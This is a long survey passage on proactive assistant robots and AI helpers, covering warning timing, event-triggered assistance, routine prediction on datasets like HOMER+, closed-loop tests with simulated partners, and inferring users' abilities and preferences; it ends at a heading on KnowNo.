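A person walking at a normal pace of about 1.4 metres per second covers less than two metres in 1.26 seconds but nearly six in 4.08 seconds, enough to cross a kitchen and step on a wet patch of floor. A hand can reach a hot pan in about a second, so even ProAgent's average error could be too long. Under the threshold rule, the benefit of a warning shrinks with every second and can reach zero before the helper is confident enough to give it.

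*Timing the Message* (2025) describes a trade-off between a prompt warning and an informative one, since speaking also takes time. "Stop!" takes perhaps half a second to say, while explaining which pan is hot and where it is takes several seconds.

Yang and colleagues' timing error ignores direction, so a warning four seconds before a burn scores the same as one four seconds after it. The average also doesn't show how much the errors vary. If 20 warnings have an average error of 4.08 seconds, all of them could be about four seconds off, or 19 could be one second off and the last more than a minute off.

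If the robot has to move, it must decide even earlier. In *Proactive Human-Robot Co-Assembly* (2023), a robot arm needed 2 to 3 seconds to reach its position, but it recognised which block a person wanted only 0.5 to 1 second before she took it. At those speeds, the arm would arrive 1 to 2.5 seconds after her hand. This still saved time compared with waiting for a command.

### Waiting until the person has finished

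A helper can wait for the person to complete an action and then look at what changed, instead of watching a continuous stream for the right moment. Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) built a robot arm that works this way in *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes*.

A depth camera measures the height of everything on a table. When the heights change by more than a small threshold over several checks in a row, the system registers that the person is moving something. It treats the event as over once the table has been still for 0.7 seconds and the changed area looks the same in repeated checks. The system waits until then to send two pictures, one from before the event and one from after, to a vision-language model, which takes images and text. The model can direct the arm to pick up an object, put it somewhere or wait. If the model's reasoning doesn't identify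 a single object, the system asks the person to choose.

In three tasks with real objects, the arm completed sums with number blocks, sorted fruit and vegetables onto mats, and put a potato on a chopping board after the person set down a peeler. It responded appropriately to 95.0% of 120 events, acting on its own in 87.5% and after asking in 7.5%. A version told the rule for each task scored 95.8%, which is not a significant difference. In these simple scenes, the before and after pictures were about as useful as being told the rule.

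When the researchers removed the trigger and queried the same model at fixed intervals, the share of appropriate responses fell to 27.5% with queries every two seconds and 31.7% with queries every second. Many of those queries came while the person's hand was in the middle of an action. The model also took about nine to eleven seconds to answer, so a plan based on a half-finished action was out of date by the time the arm began to move.

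Fixed intervals are not necessarily worse. ProAgent also checks at a fixed interval, but its timing model was trained on when to stay silent and answers in a fraction of a second. The event trigger mainly helps a slow model without such training. Because the trigger responds only to completed changes on the table, it could not warn someone whose hand is still on its way to the pan, or notice a pot boiling over while nobody touches anything.

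The 95.0% is also a poor measure of whether the help came in time. In the group's earlier paper, *Event-Driven Proactive Assistive Manipulation with Grounded Vision-Language Planning*, the person and the robot take turns. A person who didn't wait could have placed the last block herself during the ten seconds of processing before the robot's arm moves.

All 120 scenes had exactly one right move. Liu and colleagues added 60 scenes with no right move, for example because no block completed the sum. The arm picked something up anyway in 23% of them. This rate rose to 50% when the model was given the task rule, perhaps because an instruction to move something makes waiting look like a failure.

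### Too early and too late

When a robot helps too early, its partner usually reacts visibly, for example by taking a plate back off the table, redoing a step or reaching out to stop the robot. According to Spencer and colleagues in *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (2026), the moment she steps in also marks the point where the robot's behaviour became unacceptable to her.

Even correct help can come at a bad moment. *Real-Time Service Robot Replanning via Simple Button Interaction for Improved Task Success* (2026) describes an experiment by Bailey and colleagues in which a computer interrupted people either mid-task or at a natural break. Mid-task interruptions led to slower work, more errors and more anxiety. This also supports Liu and colleagues' trigger, since the end of an action is often a natural break.

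When a robot helps too late, it may bring a new rubbish bag and find that its partner has already put one in the bin, or the partner may be left waiting for something the robot was supposed to bring. A warning is too late if the accident has already happened. But if the robot notices that it is late and drops its plan, the recording shows a person working alone, just as it would if the robot had never noticed the need. Researchers therefore have to mark in advance when help would be useful.

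On the 250 clip questions, ProAgent's timing model was early 71 times, late 10 times and silent 26 times, so two thirds of its errors came from acting too soon. *From Perception to Prediction and Intervention* (Cui, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on clips. General-purpose models adapted to live video tended to respond too often and repeat themselves, while models trained to take the initiative were often silent when they should have spoken. One of these, MMDuet2, gave no warning in any of the driving clips that led up to a collision. The best model overall, OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Luna, scored 46.59 out of 100. A correct response that is four seconds off still earns 82% of the credit, which is far too generous for a collision warning.

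Clips can't show how people feel about being helped. In *Exploring Human-Robot Collaboration* (Arreghini, Iani and colleagues, 2026), 18 people built a coloured tower from memory, alone or with a mobile robot. The robot's help made the task take longer, so it would count as a failure if judged only on speedup, yet 67% of participants preferred the version that brought bricks and pointed out errors without being asked. Preferences about timing also vary with skill. In *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* (2025), six of 20 participants said that prompt help can be annoying, and that an expert might want the robot to wait longer before offering.

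## Learning household routines and testing with a user who reacts

All the helpers described so far respond to something their partner has already started. But if a partner drinks coffee at eight every morning, a helper that has watched her for a few weeks could put the mug and ground coffee on the counter before she comes into the kitchen. It has to rely on evidence from earlier days, because she hasn't yet done anything that day that suggests coffee. Habits also supply details that goal inference picks up too late. Patel and Chernova point out that a helper that follows only the current task can't tell that she takes cream and sugar until she adds them.

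### Predicting which objects will move

Most research on this problem involves predicting which objects the partner will move in roughly the next half hour, and where, so that the helper can move them first. Patel and Chernova (2022) defined the task this way in *Proactive Robot Assistance via Spatio-Temporal Object Modeling* and created a dataset for it, HOMER, which covers more than 50 days in five simulated households.

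In HOMER, each household does an activity the same way every time, so someone who has cereal and milk for breakfast never has anything else. *Predicting Routine Object Usage for Proactive Robot Assistance* (Patel, Prakash and Chernova, 2023) therefore introduces HOMER+, which has three households, 24 activities and 59 movable objects. It adds variations, such as oatmeal instead of cereal, to crowdsourced descriptions of how and when people do chores. In one household, dinner can start at any time between four and seven.

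Their system, SLaTe-PRO, works in steps of ten minutes. For each step, it compresses information about which objects moved, and any activity label such as "having breakfast", into a short list of numbers. A Transformer takes the lists from the day so far, along with the time, and predicts the next ones. Another network converts each prediction into probabilities for where every object will be. Because the Transformer's input covers everything so far that day, it can learn that someone who had breakfast at seven is unlikely to have it again at nine.

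Patel and colleagues trained the system on 60 days from each household and tested it on ten more. A prediction counted as correct only if both the object and its new location were right. The F1 score was 0.43 for the 2022 model, 0.52 for SLaTe-PRO with the same information, and 0.57 when SLaTe-PRO also received the activity labels. The score rose to 0.60 when it could ask a question before each prediction, such as whether the user would have cereal today. It asked for about 18% of its predictions, which would be around 20 questions a day if it made a prediction every ten minutes from six in the morning to midnight. The simulated partner answered all of them correctly.

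The scores depended heavily on how regular the habit was. In one household, the time when the partner used the toothpaste had a standard deviation of only five minutes, and the F1 score for the toothpaste was 0.97. For objects used in activities whose start times varied by more than an hour, the F1 score was 0.43 without questions.

Much of this regularity is simple enough to capture by counting. Gonzalez, Shovo and Ayub (2026), in *Personalized and Robust Proactive Robot Assistance with Uncertainty-Guided LLM Reasoning*, tested a model that counts which activity, and which object within it, usually followed the previous ones. On HOMER+, it scored 0.72 and SLaTe-PRO scored 0.74 on a different version of F1 that averages over activities and objects. The counting model trained in about eight seconds, while SLaTe-PRO took more than three hours. A language model with no information about the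 household's past scored 0.29. *Predictive Spatio-Temporal Scene Graphs for Semi-Static Scenes* (2026) points to a likely reason. It found that methods based on language models tend to predict where objects typically go and miss the patterns of a particular home.

HOMER+ may also make routines look more regular than they are, because its objects move only as part of an activity. Gonzalez and colleagues added movements caused by pets, toddlers and adults who tidy up. With pets in the home, for example, a version of their counting model that queries a language model when its own prediction is uncertain scored 0.2 higher than SLaTe-PRO.

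Patel and colleagues also tested SLaTe-PRO on days when the routine breaks. If the partner is on holiday, it keeps setting things out and clearing them away. If she has breakfast in bed, it treats the dishes as misplaced and tries to take them back to where she usually eats. When dinner is late, it sets the table at the usual time and puts everything back after a long delay.

### From one household to the next

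SLaTe-PRO and its predecessor need a separate model for each home, so they must first observe every new household for weeks. *FlowMaps* (2026) instead trains on some homes and tests on others with similar patterns. A helper that moves between homes could also keep training the same model, but neural networks tend to forget earlier learning when they train on something new, a problem called catastrophic forgetting.

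Bartoli, Doğan and Leite (2024), in *STREAK*, measured this on HOMER. The 2022 model correctly predicted 44% of the moved objects in the first household. After further training on the second household, it predicted only 9% of those in the first. Their own system, STREAK, uses two remedies. It keeps a sample of the data from earlier households, and it adds a penalty during training:

penalty = (λ/2) × sum of F × (new value − old value)²

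The sum runs over the network's parameters. F estimates how much the earlier predictions depend on a parameter, so the penalty is large for changing important parameters and small for changing unimportant ones. The constant λ scales the whole penalty.

After training on all five households in turn, STREAK correctly predicted 25.2% of moved objects, compared with 17.5% without the remedies and 28.2% for a model trained on all the data at once. STREAK took about half as long to train as that model.

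Bartoli and colleagues argue that a user would rather the robot missed an object than put it in the wrong place, because she would then have to find it. STREAK missed 70% of moved objects. It also predicted a move for 1.42% of the objects that stayed where they were. In a home with 50 such objects and a prediction every ten minutes, a helper that acted on every false prediction would misplace about four objects an hour.

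### Why scores on recordings are too high

All the results so far come from recordings. At each step, the researchers compare the model's prediction with what the person did next, and the recording then continues as if the helper had done nothing. If the helper misplaces a bowl, the bowl is back in its proper position for the next prediction.

If a helper puts a bowl in the wrong place in a real home, the bowl stays there. The helper's next prediction then starts from a room unlike those in its training data, which makes another error more likely. Patel and Chernova use a simple model of this in *Robots That Take Initiative*. At each step the helper makes an error with probability ε, and every error raises ε by a fixed amount k. After (1 − ε)/k errors, where ε is the starting probability, the helper gets every step wrong. If ε starts at 0.1 and k is 0.05, that takes 18 errors, which happen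 in about 51 steps on average, compared with 180 if the error rate stayed constant. If the same helper were tested on a recording, where its errors don't change the room, it would stay right 90% of the time.

This model is pessimistic because nothing in it can improve. A partner who puts the bowl back also returns the room to a state the helper has seen before. How fast errors build up in practice therefore depends on how the partner reacts, which a recording can't show.

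Successful help can also change what the user does next. Patel and Chernova imagine a busy person who always makes scrambled eggs, toast and hash browns. If a robot takes over the toast and hash browns, she may have time to make a vegetable omelette instead. A helper trained on recordings of her usual breakfasts would still prepare for scrambled eggs, and would score well on a test based on those recordings. Patel and Chernova prove that a helper that plans for such changes does at least as well as one that is optimal for the recorded goals, and does better whenever the changes lead to goals that the other helper serves poorly.

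### A partner who accepts, undoes or redirects

Closed-loop evaluation tests a helper with a partner who reacts to it. The partner in *Watch-And-Help* reacted to the helper, but only within a single chore. Patel and Chernova run the routines from HOMER+ in VirtualHome over several weeks, so a helper's mistakes can affect later days. They retrain each helper every five days on everything that has happened, including its own actions.

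The scripted partner follows the recorded routine except in two cases. She skips any move the helper has already made, and if an object isn't where she expects, she fetches it from wherever the helper left it.

For the other partner, a language model (OpenAI's older GPT-4o-mini) decides what she does when the helper's move of an object differs from her own next planned move for it. She can accept the change, undo it, or take the object where she needs it. In one example, the helper has put her laptop on the sofa, and she plans to use it at her desk soon. Her instructions are to save effort, so carrying it straight to the desk makes more sense than putting it back first. She is meant to undo a move mainly when leaving the object there would do harm, as with raw steak in a kitchen cabinet.

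The researchers then compare her actions with the recording, which shows what she would have done alone:

net actions saved = (actions she skipped − extra actions to undo the helper's moves) / actions in the recording

perturbed actions = actions she had to change because the helper had moved the object / actions in the recording

Suppose the recording has 100 actions. The helper makes 30 of them unnecessary, but the user undoes eight of its other moves and has to fetch ten objects from unexpected places. Net actions saved are then 22%, and perturbed actions are 10%. Patel and Chernova report the two separately because a perturbed action can take hardly any extra effort, such as picking up a bowl from the next counter, or a lot, such as searching every cupboard for it.

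### What happened to the scores

SLaTe-PRO's F1 score fell from 0.634 on recordings to 0.264 with the scripted partner and 0.216 with the language-model partner. STREAK's fell from 0.677 on recordings to 0.296 with the scripted partner and 0.002 with the language-model partner. In the table below, GAP is Patel and Chernova's own method, and the oracle knows the partner's future moves but acts only one step ahead.

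| Helper | Net saved, scripted partner | Perturbed, scripted partner | Net saved, language-model partner | Perturbed, language-model partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SLaTe-PRO | 16.6% | 11.8% | 2.1% | 18.1% |
| STREAK | 20.3% | 48.3% | −159.9% | 10.6% |
| Plainly prompted language model | 19.5% | 25.2% | −174.5% | 62.1% |
| GAP | 30.8% | 10.1% | 17.7% | 11.7% |
| Oracle | 51.3% | 8.8% | 44.4% | 8.2% |

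The drop in F1 exaggerates the problem somewhat. Even the oracle reached only 0.617 with the language-model partner, because it can't act before the partner when the partner makes several moves in the same ten minutes, so SLaTe-PRO could not have matched its 0.634 on recordings. But its 0.216 is still only about a third of the oracle's score, and the net savings leave little doubt that the help was poor.

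A figure of −174.5% means the partner's extra moves far outnumbered the moves she was spared. On a day with 68 moves, like one that Patel and Chernova reproduce, she would make about 119 more than if she lived alone. The researchers limited STREAK to two moves per step with this partner because its behaviour otherwise became uncontrolled. Without that limit, its result would probably have been worse.

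The scripted partner never undoes anything, so net savings with her can't be negative. A helper can fill her home with misplaced objects without reducing net savings, as long as she doesn't need them. This probably explains much of the difference in results between the two partners, and it makes the scripted partner too lenient a test to use alone.

The plainly prompted model was also GPT-4o-mini. At every step, its instructions asked for up to ten moves to make immediately, which gave it little reason to wait. A stronger model with a better prompt might do much less damage, so the −174.5% is stronger evidence about this set-up than about language models in general.

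### How GAP works

GAP (grounding, anticipation and planning) builds its own list of goals from a log of object movements, such as a bowl going from the cupboard to the table at 8:10. Each day, a language model divides the log into activities and names them. It can reuse, merge or rename earlier activities, so "cereal for breakfast" may become "cereal or oatmeal breakfast" after a few days.

For each goal, it then builds a task graph from the partner's past behaviour. Each node represents a move, such as moving milk to the table, and includes how long after the start of the activity the move usually happens. The connections show how often one move follows another.

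A particle filter with 1,000 guesses tracks what the partner is doing now. Each guess can contain up to three unfinished goals, so if she starts clearing up while the pasta is cooking, GAP can still keep dinner as one of her goals. The filter checks whether each new action continues one of these goals, starts another, or fits none of them. The last possibility has a small fixed probability, which lets the filter handle detours. When she undoes one of the helper's moves, guesses that had counted that move as progress lose weight.

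For goals she hasn't started, a Transformer predicts which one comes next and when. The planner collects possible moves from both the current goal and the predicted one, and adjusts each move's score in three ways:

- It lowers the score if an earlier step with the same object is still missing.
- It checks that the move isn't too early. The permitted lead time starts at 30 minutes, grows by about 1.7 minutes after a success and shrinks by about 3.3 minutes after a rejection.
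- It estimates from experience how likely the partner is to accept this object in this place, and it avoids repeating a move she has just rejected.

The lead-time rule stops changing on average when she rejects one move in three. That rejection rate may be acceptable when the robot moves mugs, but carrying hot pans would need a much stricter rule.

GAP considers any move with a confidence above 0.1. The threshold rule would require a probability above 0.5, because undoing a wrong move takes as much work as a correct one saves, but the planner's other checks reject many poor candidates. With the language-model partner, 62% of the moves for current goals and 53% of those for future goals were correct. About a quarter of GAP's moves were for future goals.

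Learning from days that include the helper's own actions has mixed effects. In a variant with the scripted partner, GAP only watched until the final five days. Its net savings were higher, at 36.1% instead of 30.8%, because it had learned from undisturbed routines. But it also perturbed 16.0% of the partner's actions instead of 10.1%, perhaps because it had no earlier rejections to learn from. Patel and Chernova also tried deleting rejected moves from the training data, but net savings fell by 14.3 percentage points and perturbed actions rose by 19.1.

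### A procedure for judging a proactive helper

These results suggest a way to test any helper that acts on routines:

1. Record or simulate several weeks without the helper and count the partner's actions.
2. Run the same weeks with the helper and a partner who can accept, undo or redirect its moves. Keep its mistakes in the home and in its training data.
3. Report net actions saved and perturbed actions separately, for each household as well as on average.
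4. Compare the helper with an oracle, a simple counting model, and no helper at all.
5. Interrupt the routine, restore it, and later repeat the interruption.

Dividing net actions saved by perturbed actions gives the average number of extra actions each disruption can cause before the help stops being worthwhile. For GAP with the language-model partner, this is 17.7/11.7, or about 1.5, so she would be better off without GAP if finding a displaced object took more than 1.5 extra actions on average. The ratio is 5.4 for the oracle and 0.1 for SLaTe-PRO. SLaTe-PRO's average net saving of 2.1% has a standard deviation of 7.5 percentage points across just three households, so it probably made more work in at least one of them.

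The counting model did almost as well as SLaTe-PRO on recordings, so it belongs in the comparison, but Gonzalez and colleagues didn't test it with a partner who reacts.

Interrupting a household routine twice in the same way tests whether a helper remembers the first interruption. In *How Should a Home Robot Update Its Memories When Human Routines Change?*, Wang and Srivastava (2026) simulated homes where a resident falls ill, recovers and falls ill again. A robot had to find objects, some of which were in different rooms during the illness. One version followed a simple rule of looking where the object was last seen, then in the room before that. On the first day of the first illness, the share of moved objects that it found in the first room it checked fell by 59 percentage points. On the first day of the second illness, that share fell by only 31 points. For a version that relied on a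 language model's written summaries, the drops were 51 and 48 points. The summaries recorded that a glass was in the bedroom in the afternoon, but they never recorded that anyone was ill.

That comparison covered only three households, so Wang and Srivastava take the result to show the direction of the effect, not its precise size. The result still raises a question about GAP, which can give recent days more weight than older ones. This weighting helps when a habit changes for good, but it could also make GAP forget what the partner needed the last time she was ill.

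### What the simulated partner leaves out

Patel and Chernova's closed-loop test is still a simulation in which one language model stands in for a person. The model receives a complete list of the partner's moves for the next two hours, which few people could write down, and it responds to each mistake separately. A real person might lose patience after repeated mistakes and switch the robot off, change her routine to suit the robot, or ignore a mistake because she is in a hurry.

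The test counts every action equally, so moving a spoon for the partner counts as much help as moving a heavy pot. It also doesn't measure whether the partner enjoys a task. Someone who likes making her own coffee may not want a robot to do it, even if that saves her three moves.

The language-model partner's goals hardly change either. She can start on a later goal early but can't add a new one, so she never makes the omelette. The test covers the effects of misplaced objects much better than the effects of freed time, which Patel and Chernova leave to long-term studies of how people adapt to a robot.

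## Fitting help to one person's abilities and preferences

To decide whether to fetch a serving bowl from the top shelf, a helper needs to know more than that its partner wants the bowl. A partner in a wheelchair may be unable to reach the shelf, while another can reach it slowly and wants to do so without help. The helper therefore has to estimate the partner's goal, her abilities and her preferences about what to do herself. Her behaviour depends on all three together.

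### One failed reach, three explanations

If the partner reaches towards the bowl, lowers her arm without it and starts laying out forks, the helper can offer to get the bowl down and watch what she does next.

| Explanation | What is going on | Her likely response to the offer |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | She has decided she doesn't need the bowl | She declines, and the bowl stays on the shelf |
| Ability | She wants the bowl but can't reach it | She accepts and uses it |
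| Preference | She plans to get it herself with a grabber after laying the forks | She declines, then fetches it |

Accepting the bowl doesn't prove that she couldn't reach it, since plenty of people who could would still be glad of the help. The helper can learn more from a day when it is busy elsewhere, because if the bowl still ends up on the table, she can get it herself. The explanations can also overlap, since someone may be unable to reach a shelf and still not want a robot to do it for her.

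A helper that ignores ability will tend to mistake a failed reach for a lack of interest. Suppose, as an invented example, that a helper starts with a belief of 0.5 that its partner wants a bowl on a shelf. It assumes she can reach the bowl, so she would fail to get it with probability 0.05 if she wanted it and would leave without it with probability 0.3 if she was only looking. When she comes away without the bowl, Bayes' rule lowers the belief to 0.14. If the helper instead allows a 30% chance that she can't reach the shelf, in which case she would come away without the bowl with probability 0.9 even if she wanted it, the probability of that outcome given that she wants the bowl rises to 0.7 × 0.05 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.305. The belief then stays at about 0.5, and if she does want the bowl, there is an 89% chance (0.27/0.305) that she can't reach it.

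### Helping only with the step she can't do

In *Smart Help*, Cao, Wang and colleagues (2024) trained a helper to estimate its partner's goals and abilities together. The simulated partner makes breakfast, makes coffee or tidies a room. Six numbers between 0 and 1 describe her abilities: how high she can reach, how much she can lift, and how well she can open things, close them, switch them on and switch them off. The helper has to find the bottleneck, a step that her goal requires but her abilities don't allow.

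One neural network, trained on simulated recordings labelled with the correct goals and abilities, estimates the partner's current goal and abilities from her last few steps. A second network learns by trial and error how to act on those estimates. It earns 20 points for completing one of the partner's subgoals but loses 30 if she could have completed it alone, so unnecessary help scores a net −10.

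In one episode, the partner wants to cook a potato but can't open the microwave. The trained helper opens the door and leaves the rest to her. A version trained without the penalty opens the door too, but later also switches the microwave off for her.

The test used ten new kitchens and 14 combinations of task and abilities, and in every combination the partner would fail the task alone. Cao and colleagues report four familiar measures (tasks completed, subgoals completed, number of steps, and success adjusted for route length) and two new ones. The helping rate is how often the helper helped when the partner needed it, and helping necessity is the share of the helper's help that the partner needed.

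| Helper | Tasks completed | Helping rate | Helping necessity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random actions | 7.4% | 5.7% | 5.4% |
| GPT-3.5 | 34.5% | 38.1% | 38.2% |
| Smart Help without the penalty | 48.8% | 49.6% | 45.5% |
| Smart Help | 48.3% | 50.6% | 49.8% |
| Planner given the true goal | 59.3% | 67.8% | 61.0% |

The penalty made help slightly more selective, with almost no drop in completed tasks. However, the formula for helping necessity counts every failed task as zero, so the result should never exceed the share of tasks completed, but it does in three rows. The researchers must have calculated it differently from the published formula, which makes a gain of four percentage points hard to interpret.

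The order of training mattered more. The helper first practised without the penalty for 840 rounds. A version trained with the penalty from the start completed only 18.1% of tasks, probably because it learned that helping was risky before it had learned to help.

Smart Help infers ability but not preference. The penalty is the same for every partner, so the helper assumes that each partner wants to do everything she can. A tired partner who can open the microwave but would rather not must still open it herself. The researchers also created the disabilities themselves, and these disabilities fit the six numbers that the helper estimates. Pain that comes and goes, or a hand that shakes only when the partner is tired, would fit those numbers less well.

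### Following a partner with a camera

Smart Help reads objects and actions directly from the simulator. The helper in *Constrained Human-AI Cooperation* (CHAIC), a challenge from Du, Lyu and colleagues (2024), has only colour and depth images from its own viewpoint. It has to follow its partner to see what she is struggling with, which takes time it could spend carrying things.

CHAIC has four constrained partners: a child who can reach no higher than 1.5 metres, a wheelchair user, an adult walking a bicycle with a child who may run off, and a frail person with a sixth of normal strength. A partner can still succeed at an action beyond their limits, but the chance falls the further the action exceeds them. In each of eight tasks, the partner must find objects and carry them to a destination. The score is the percentage of these objects that the partner and assistant deliver before time runs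 out.

| Task | Partner alone | With rule-based helper | With GPT-4 helper | With oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 53 | 64 | 65 | 77 |
| Child, objects high up | 30 | 35 | 38 | 49 |
| Child, containers high up | 37 | 45 | 49 | 69 |
| Child, destination high up | 28 | 35 | 36 | 61 |
| Wheelchair, objects on the floor | 51 | 66 | 70 | 82 |
| Wheelchair, obstacles between rooms | 7 | 44 | 42 | 60 |
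| Bicycle, shopping | 37 | 49 | 58 | 61 |
| Frail partner, moving furniture | 17 | 65 | 69 | 76 |

A separate video model labels what the GPT-4 helper's partner does, including failed attempts to pick things up or put them down, and GPT-4 uses the labels to choose the next job. This helper beat the rule-based one in seven tasks, but by only one to nine percentage points, with standard errors of two to five. The rule-based helper doesn't try to infer which objects the partner wants, so most of the benefit seems to come from having a second agent share the work.

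Du and colleagues also measured the share of the helper's deliveries that the partner wanted. It ranged from 25% to 74% for the GPT-4 helper and from 82% to 91% for the oracle. They did not directly measure whether the helper recognised the partner's physical limits. The task with obstacles comes closest to measuring this, because clearing a path would let the wheelchair user move freely. The helpers based on language models often left the obstacles in place and carried objects themselves.

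When the same researchers tried the Smart Help method in CHAIC, the helper and its partner together delivered less than the partner did alone in five of the eight tasks. The researchers blame the difficulty of learning from images and the slow simulator, which limited training. Both challenges are early work and used models that are now several generations old, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. The CHAIC partners also follow hand-written rules and never get tired, find a workaround or ask for a different kind of help.

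An assistant may also fail to use what it knows about a person's limits. In *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026), five disabled participants described chat assistants that ignored a physical limit they had stated. One had told an assistant about their muscular dystrophy, but when they later felt unwell, it suggested getting up for a walk. A robot could make the same mistake by leaving a glass on a shelf that its partner has already failed to reach.

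### What she would rather do herself

How much people want to do themselves depends on the job. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to rank four kinds of home robot for various chores, from a fully autonomous one to one they would steer themselves. Participants wanted more control over riskier chores, such as making a snack for a child with allergies, so a single setting for how much help a person likes would be too crude. The participants were all under 35 and were imagining the robots, so the survey is weak evidence about people who need help every day. For those people, unwanted help can also mean a loss of independence.

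A helper could learn such preferences from the jobs that its partner hands over. Aliasghari and Nejat (2026), in *PARAssist*, describe a robot that compares what a person does alone with what she asks the robot to do. A vision-language model rates the physical and mental demands of each task, and a classifier learns which demands usually lead to a request. When she says something vague, such as "help me", the robot scores each possible job:

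score = relevance to the situation × probability that she wants help with such a job

Suppose wiping the table has a relevance of 0.8 but a probability of 0.3, because she nearly always does light work herself. Lifting down a heavy box has a relevance of 0.6 and a probability of 0.9. Multiplying the two numbers gives 0.24 for the table and 0.54 for the box, so the robot offers to get the box.

The first number mostly reflects her goal, but the second still mixes ability with preference. She may ask for help with heavy boxes because she can't lift them or because she dislikes lifting. The difference hardly affects what the robot should offer today, but it matters when she recovers from an injury, since someone who disliked lifting all along will still want help. Aliasghari and Nejat deal with change by training only on recent days. Their method also counts any job she did alone as one she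 didn't want help with, although the robot may just have been in another room.

### How she likes it done

Even a partner who is happy to hand over a job usually has preferences about how it is done, such as washing fruit before cutting it or keeping eggs in the pantry. PBP, a 2026 benchmark, tests whether AI models can infer these preferences from behaviour. *Inferring the Unspoken*, by Xu, Yang and colleagues, defines 290 of them. In each test, a model receives three unlabelled recordings of a simulated person and then a vague instruction in a new room, such as "prepare an apple".

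The InTU method makes the model put the preference into words before it plans. The researchers count how many actions they would have to add, delete or replace to turn the model's plan into the correct one. The table covers preferences about where things go and what order steps happen in.

| Model and input | Planning directly | Stating the preference first | Given the true preference |
|---|---|---|---|
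| Gemini 3.1 Pro, video | 16.6 | 8.4 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5.5, exact list of actions | 14.0 | 7.5 | 5.0 |

Telling the models the person's preference roughly halved their errors. When the preference was about where things go, both models made almost no errors once they knew it, so the main difficulty was working it out. Gemini identified the right preference 58% of the time from video, while GPT-5.5 did so 85% of the time from a perfect record of the actions.

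The models inferred some of the preferences from common sense. GPT-5.5 identified 82% of the preferences about where things go without any recordings and 92% with them, so many of the researchers' preferences must be ones that a stranger would guess. For preferences about order, its accuracy rose from 19% without recordings to 78% with them, which is much better evidence that it learned from the person's behaviour.

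Remembering a preference that someone has stated is easier. In *CarryOn*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built a robot that stores what people tell it about their tastes. When told only to make a sandwich after a restart, it chose all 24 steps correctly. When people had changed their dietary preference in a later conversation, it chose 20 of 24 correctly.

### Several days with the same person

In *COOPERA* (Ma, Lu and colleagues, 2025), a language model simulates the person being helped. It first writes her a personality, with a job, habits and scores on five standard traits. Then, for each hour from nine in the morning to nine at night, it chooses an intention that suits her, such as exercise, and breaks that intention into smaller tasks. The robot watches her do the first task and guesses what would help with the rest. Every evening she gives the robot feedback, which it uses to update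 its profile of her and retrain the part that filters its guesses.

The robot's help improved over the days. On a scale based on F1, it scored 0.27 when it first met a person. After training with that person in four homes, it scored 0.47 in a fifth home it had never seen. Training with three other people raised its score with a new person only from 0.26 to 0.34. When the robot alternated between three people in one home, removing its estimates of their traits cut its final score from 0.44 to 0.24.

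These simulated people may be unusually easy for the robot to learn about, because the models that play the person and the robot come from the same family, Meta's Llama. The robot's score fell by 0.02 to 0.08 in all four versions of the test when it used a different model. Ma and colleagues also used the recorded intentions of six real people over five days and got scores close to those for simulated people, but a language model still turned those intentions into tasks. Personality in COOPERA determines only what people do, not which jobs they want to keep for themselves.

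Lee, Park and colleagues (2026), in *An Agentic Framework for Proactive Robots with Procedural Assistance Memory*, had a robot arm help a real person with a much narrower routine of eating cereal at a desk and then working on a laptop. The robot's memory is a page of structured text that divides the routine into phases and lists what to do in each. If the bowl is empty, for example, the robot should bring the cereal before breakfast but put the bowl away afterwards. During the day, a vision-language model reads this text and the latest camera images about once a second, then chooses a task or does nothing. At night, it reviews the day's video and rewrites the memory, without retraining.

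The researchers tested these choices on recordings of one person, each about four minutes long, from five days. The average F1 score over six tasks rose from 0.20 on the first day to 0.59 on the fifth. The same model without a memory scored 0.25 on the fifth day, and a plain list of rules without phases reached 0.37. The delay before the robot chose the right task fell from about five seconds to one. The memory helped most with bringing milk, which scored 0.75 on the last day with the memory and 0.01 without it, because pouring cereal doesn't show whether this person takes milk.

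The memory also made the robot more likely to act when it should have done nothing. On the fifth day, it chose a task in about 31 of 118 such seconds, compared with 18 for the model without a memory. When the person switched to a different routine, the robot did worse with its old memory than with none on the first day, but it recovered after one nightly update. In separate trials, the robot's arm delivered the milk in only three of ten attempts.

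Many of the false alarms came when she briefly handled an object without going on to the next step. Lee and colleagues write that the robot should often ask in such cases, but their system cannot ask.

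## Asking, signalling and probing to find out the goal

A helper that can't tell whether its partner wants milk with her cereal can wait for an instruction, ask her, or act on a guess. If it waits, she has to notice that it could help and tell it what to do. If it asks, it takes a moment of her attention, which adds up when a system asks around 20 questions a day, as SLaTe-PRO does. If it guesses wrong, she has to undo the mistake.

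### Who should take the initiative

Designers of office software argued about this before home robots existed. *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, an essay from that debate, describes two camps. One wanted programs that sense what a user is doing and act automatically, while the other wanted better tools for users to inspect and change things themselves.

When a robot waits to be asked, the person stays in control and nothing moves unexpectedly. But Patel and Chernova point out that giving instructions is itself work, which is a reason for robots to take the initiative. People who need help also don't always ask for it. *Analyzing Reluctance to Ask for Help When Cooperating With Robots* examined this reluctance by giving 20 people a puzzle with deliberate errors.

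Experiments support both letting the robot decide when to help and leaving that decision to the user. In *Initiative in Robot Assistance during Collaborative Task Execution*, Baraglia, Cakmak and colleagues (2016) had 18 people work with a robot that helped on request, only when it detected a need, or whenever it could. Teamwork was best when the robot helped whenever it could, but people preferred help on request to help only when the robot detected a need. In *Impact of Robot Initiative on Human-Robot Collaboration*, users preferred a robot that decided when to help over one that needed an instruction for every action, although they were more afraid of it. In *When May I Help You?*, Vitry, Maeder and colleagues (2026) found that introverts and people with experience of robots judged initiative differently from others.

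### When a question is worth asking

Horvitz added asking to the threshold rule. Let Q be the cost of a question, B the benefit of a correct action and C the cost of a wrong one. If the partner always answers correctly, asking is worth p × B − Q. It is then the best of the three choices when

Q / B < p < 1 − Q / C

In the earlier plate example (B = 10 steps, C = 15), suppose asking a question is as bad as losing 2 steps. The helper should then do nothing if it is less than 20% sure of the goal, ask if it is between 20% and 87% sure, and act if it is more sure than that. If a mistake were as bad as losing 1,000 steps instead of 15, the helper should ask unless it is at least 99.8% sure.

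Waiting for the partner's next action can still be better than asking. At a probability of 0.7, asking is worth 5 steps, while waiting was worth 5.6 in the earlier example.

### KnowNo and its guarantee

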